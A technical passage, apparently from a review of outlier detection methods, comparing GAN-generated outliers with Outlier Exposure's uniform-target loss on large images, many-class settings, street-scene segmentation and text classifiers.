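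Lee and colleagues tested their GAN on small images with ten classes. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR image, and the generator has to produce convincing detail throughout. In the ImageNet-100 comparison by Liao and colleagues, the GAN method accepted 85% of outliers, far more than an ordinary classifier did.

The uniform target itself works on large images. In the test by Bitterwolf and colleagues with nine animal classes from ImageNet, it cut the average share of outliers missed from 36.7% to 4.3%. The share fell from 73.2% to 0.04% for cars and from 50.2% to 0.2% for aircraft, but only from 60.1% to 21.1% for flowers. A likely reason is that the training outliers, ImageNet's other classes, include many vehicles but very few flowers.

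With many classes, the loss can also heavily penalize predictions whose confidence is already low. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes divides 99% of its probability equally among ten of them and the rest equally among the other 990. Its confidence is only 0.10, so a detector would probably flag the input. Yet its divergence from uniform is 4.5, more than the 3.8 of a ten-class classifier that is 99% sure of one answer. The loss continues to penalize the classifier until all 1,000 classes are equally probable, which may do little for detection. The generator has a similar problem, since its KL term reaches zero only where all 1,000 classes are equally probable.

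Every method that Udayangani and colleagues compared performs poorly on long-tailed ImageNet. Outlier Exposure accepted 88.2% of outliers, and the lowest rate was 78.1%, for a pretrained network using nearest-neighbour distance as the score. Unequal class sizes contribute to these results, so they don't isolate the effect of the number of classes.

Driving systems need a prediction for each part of a large image, and for this task ordinary photographs can replace a generator. Meta-OOD applies the uniform-target loss to scenes from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Other methods cut objects out of such photographs, paste them into street scenes, and treat every pasted pixel as a training outlier. Choi and colleagues found that a trained network assigned such pixels to its 19 classes very unevenly, and used their balanced energy loss to correct for this. A possible weakness of pasting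 is that the network learns to recognise the cut edges.

#### Text

The GAN method doesn't carry over directly to text, because its generator learns from gradients that pass through the generated sample. Words are discrete, and a tiny change in the generator's weights usually leaves the chosen word the same, so there is no useful gradient. The uniform target doesn't have this problem when the outliers are real sentences, and Outlier Exposure worked well for the newsgroup classifier.

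The method is a poor fit for a language model that predicts the next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the uniform target would give "the" a probability of 0.00002, the same as the rarest token. This is an extreme case of the problem of unequal classes, and a model that met the target would produce gibberish. A reply such as "I don't know" is closer to a reject class, because developers can train a model to give it as a separate output when it can't answer a question.

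For text classifiers, pretraining is an alternative to generating outliers. Udayangani and colleagues cite earlier work in which pretrained transformers improved outlier detection in language. They saw a similar improvement with pretrained image networks in their own experiments.
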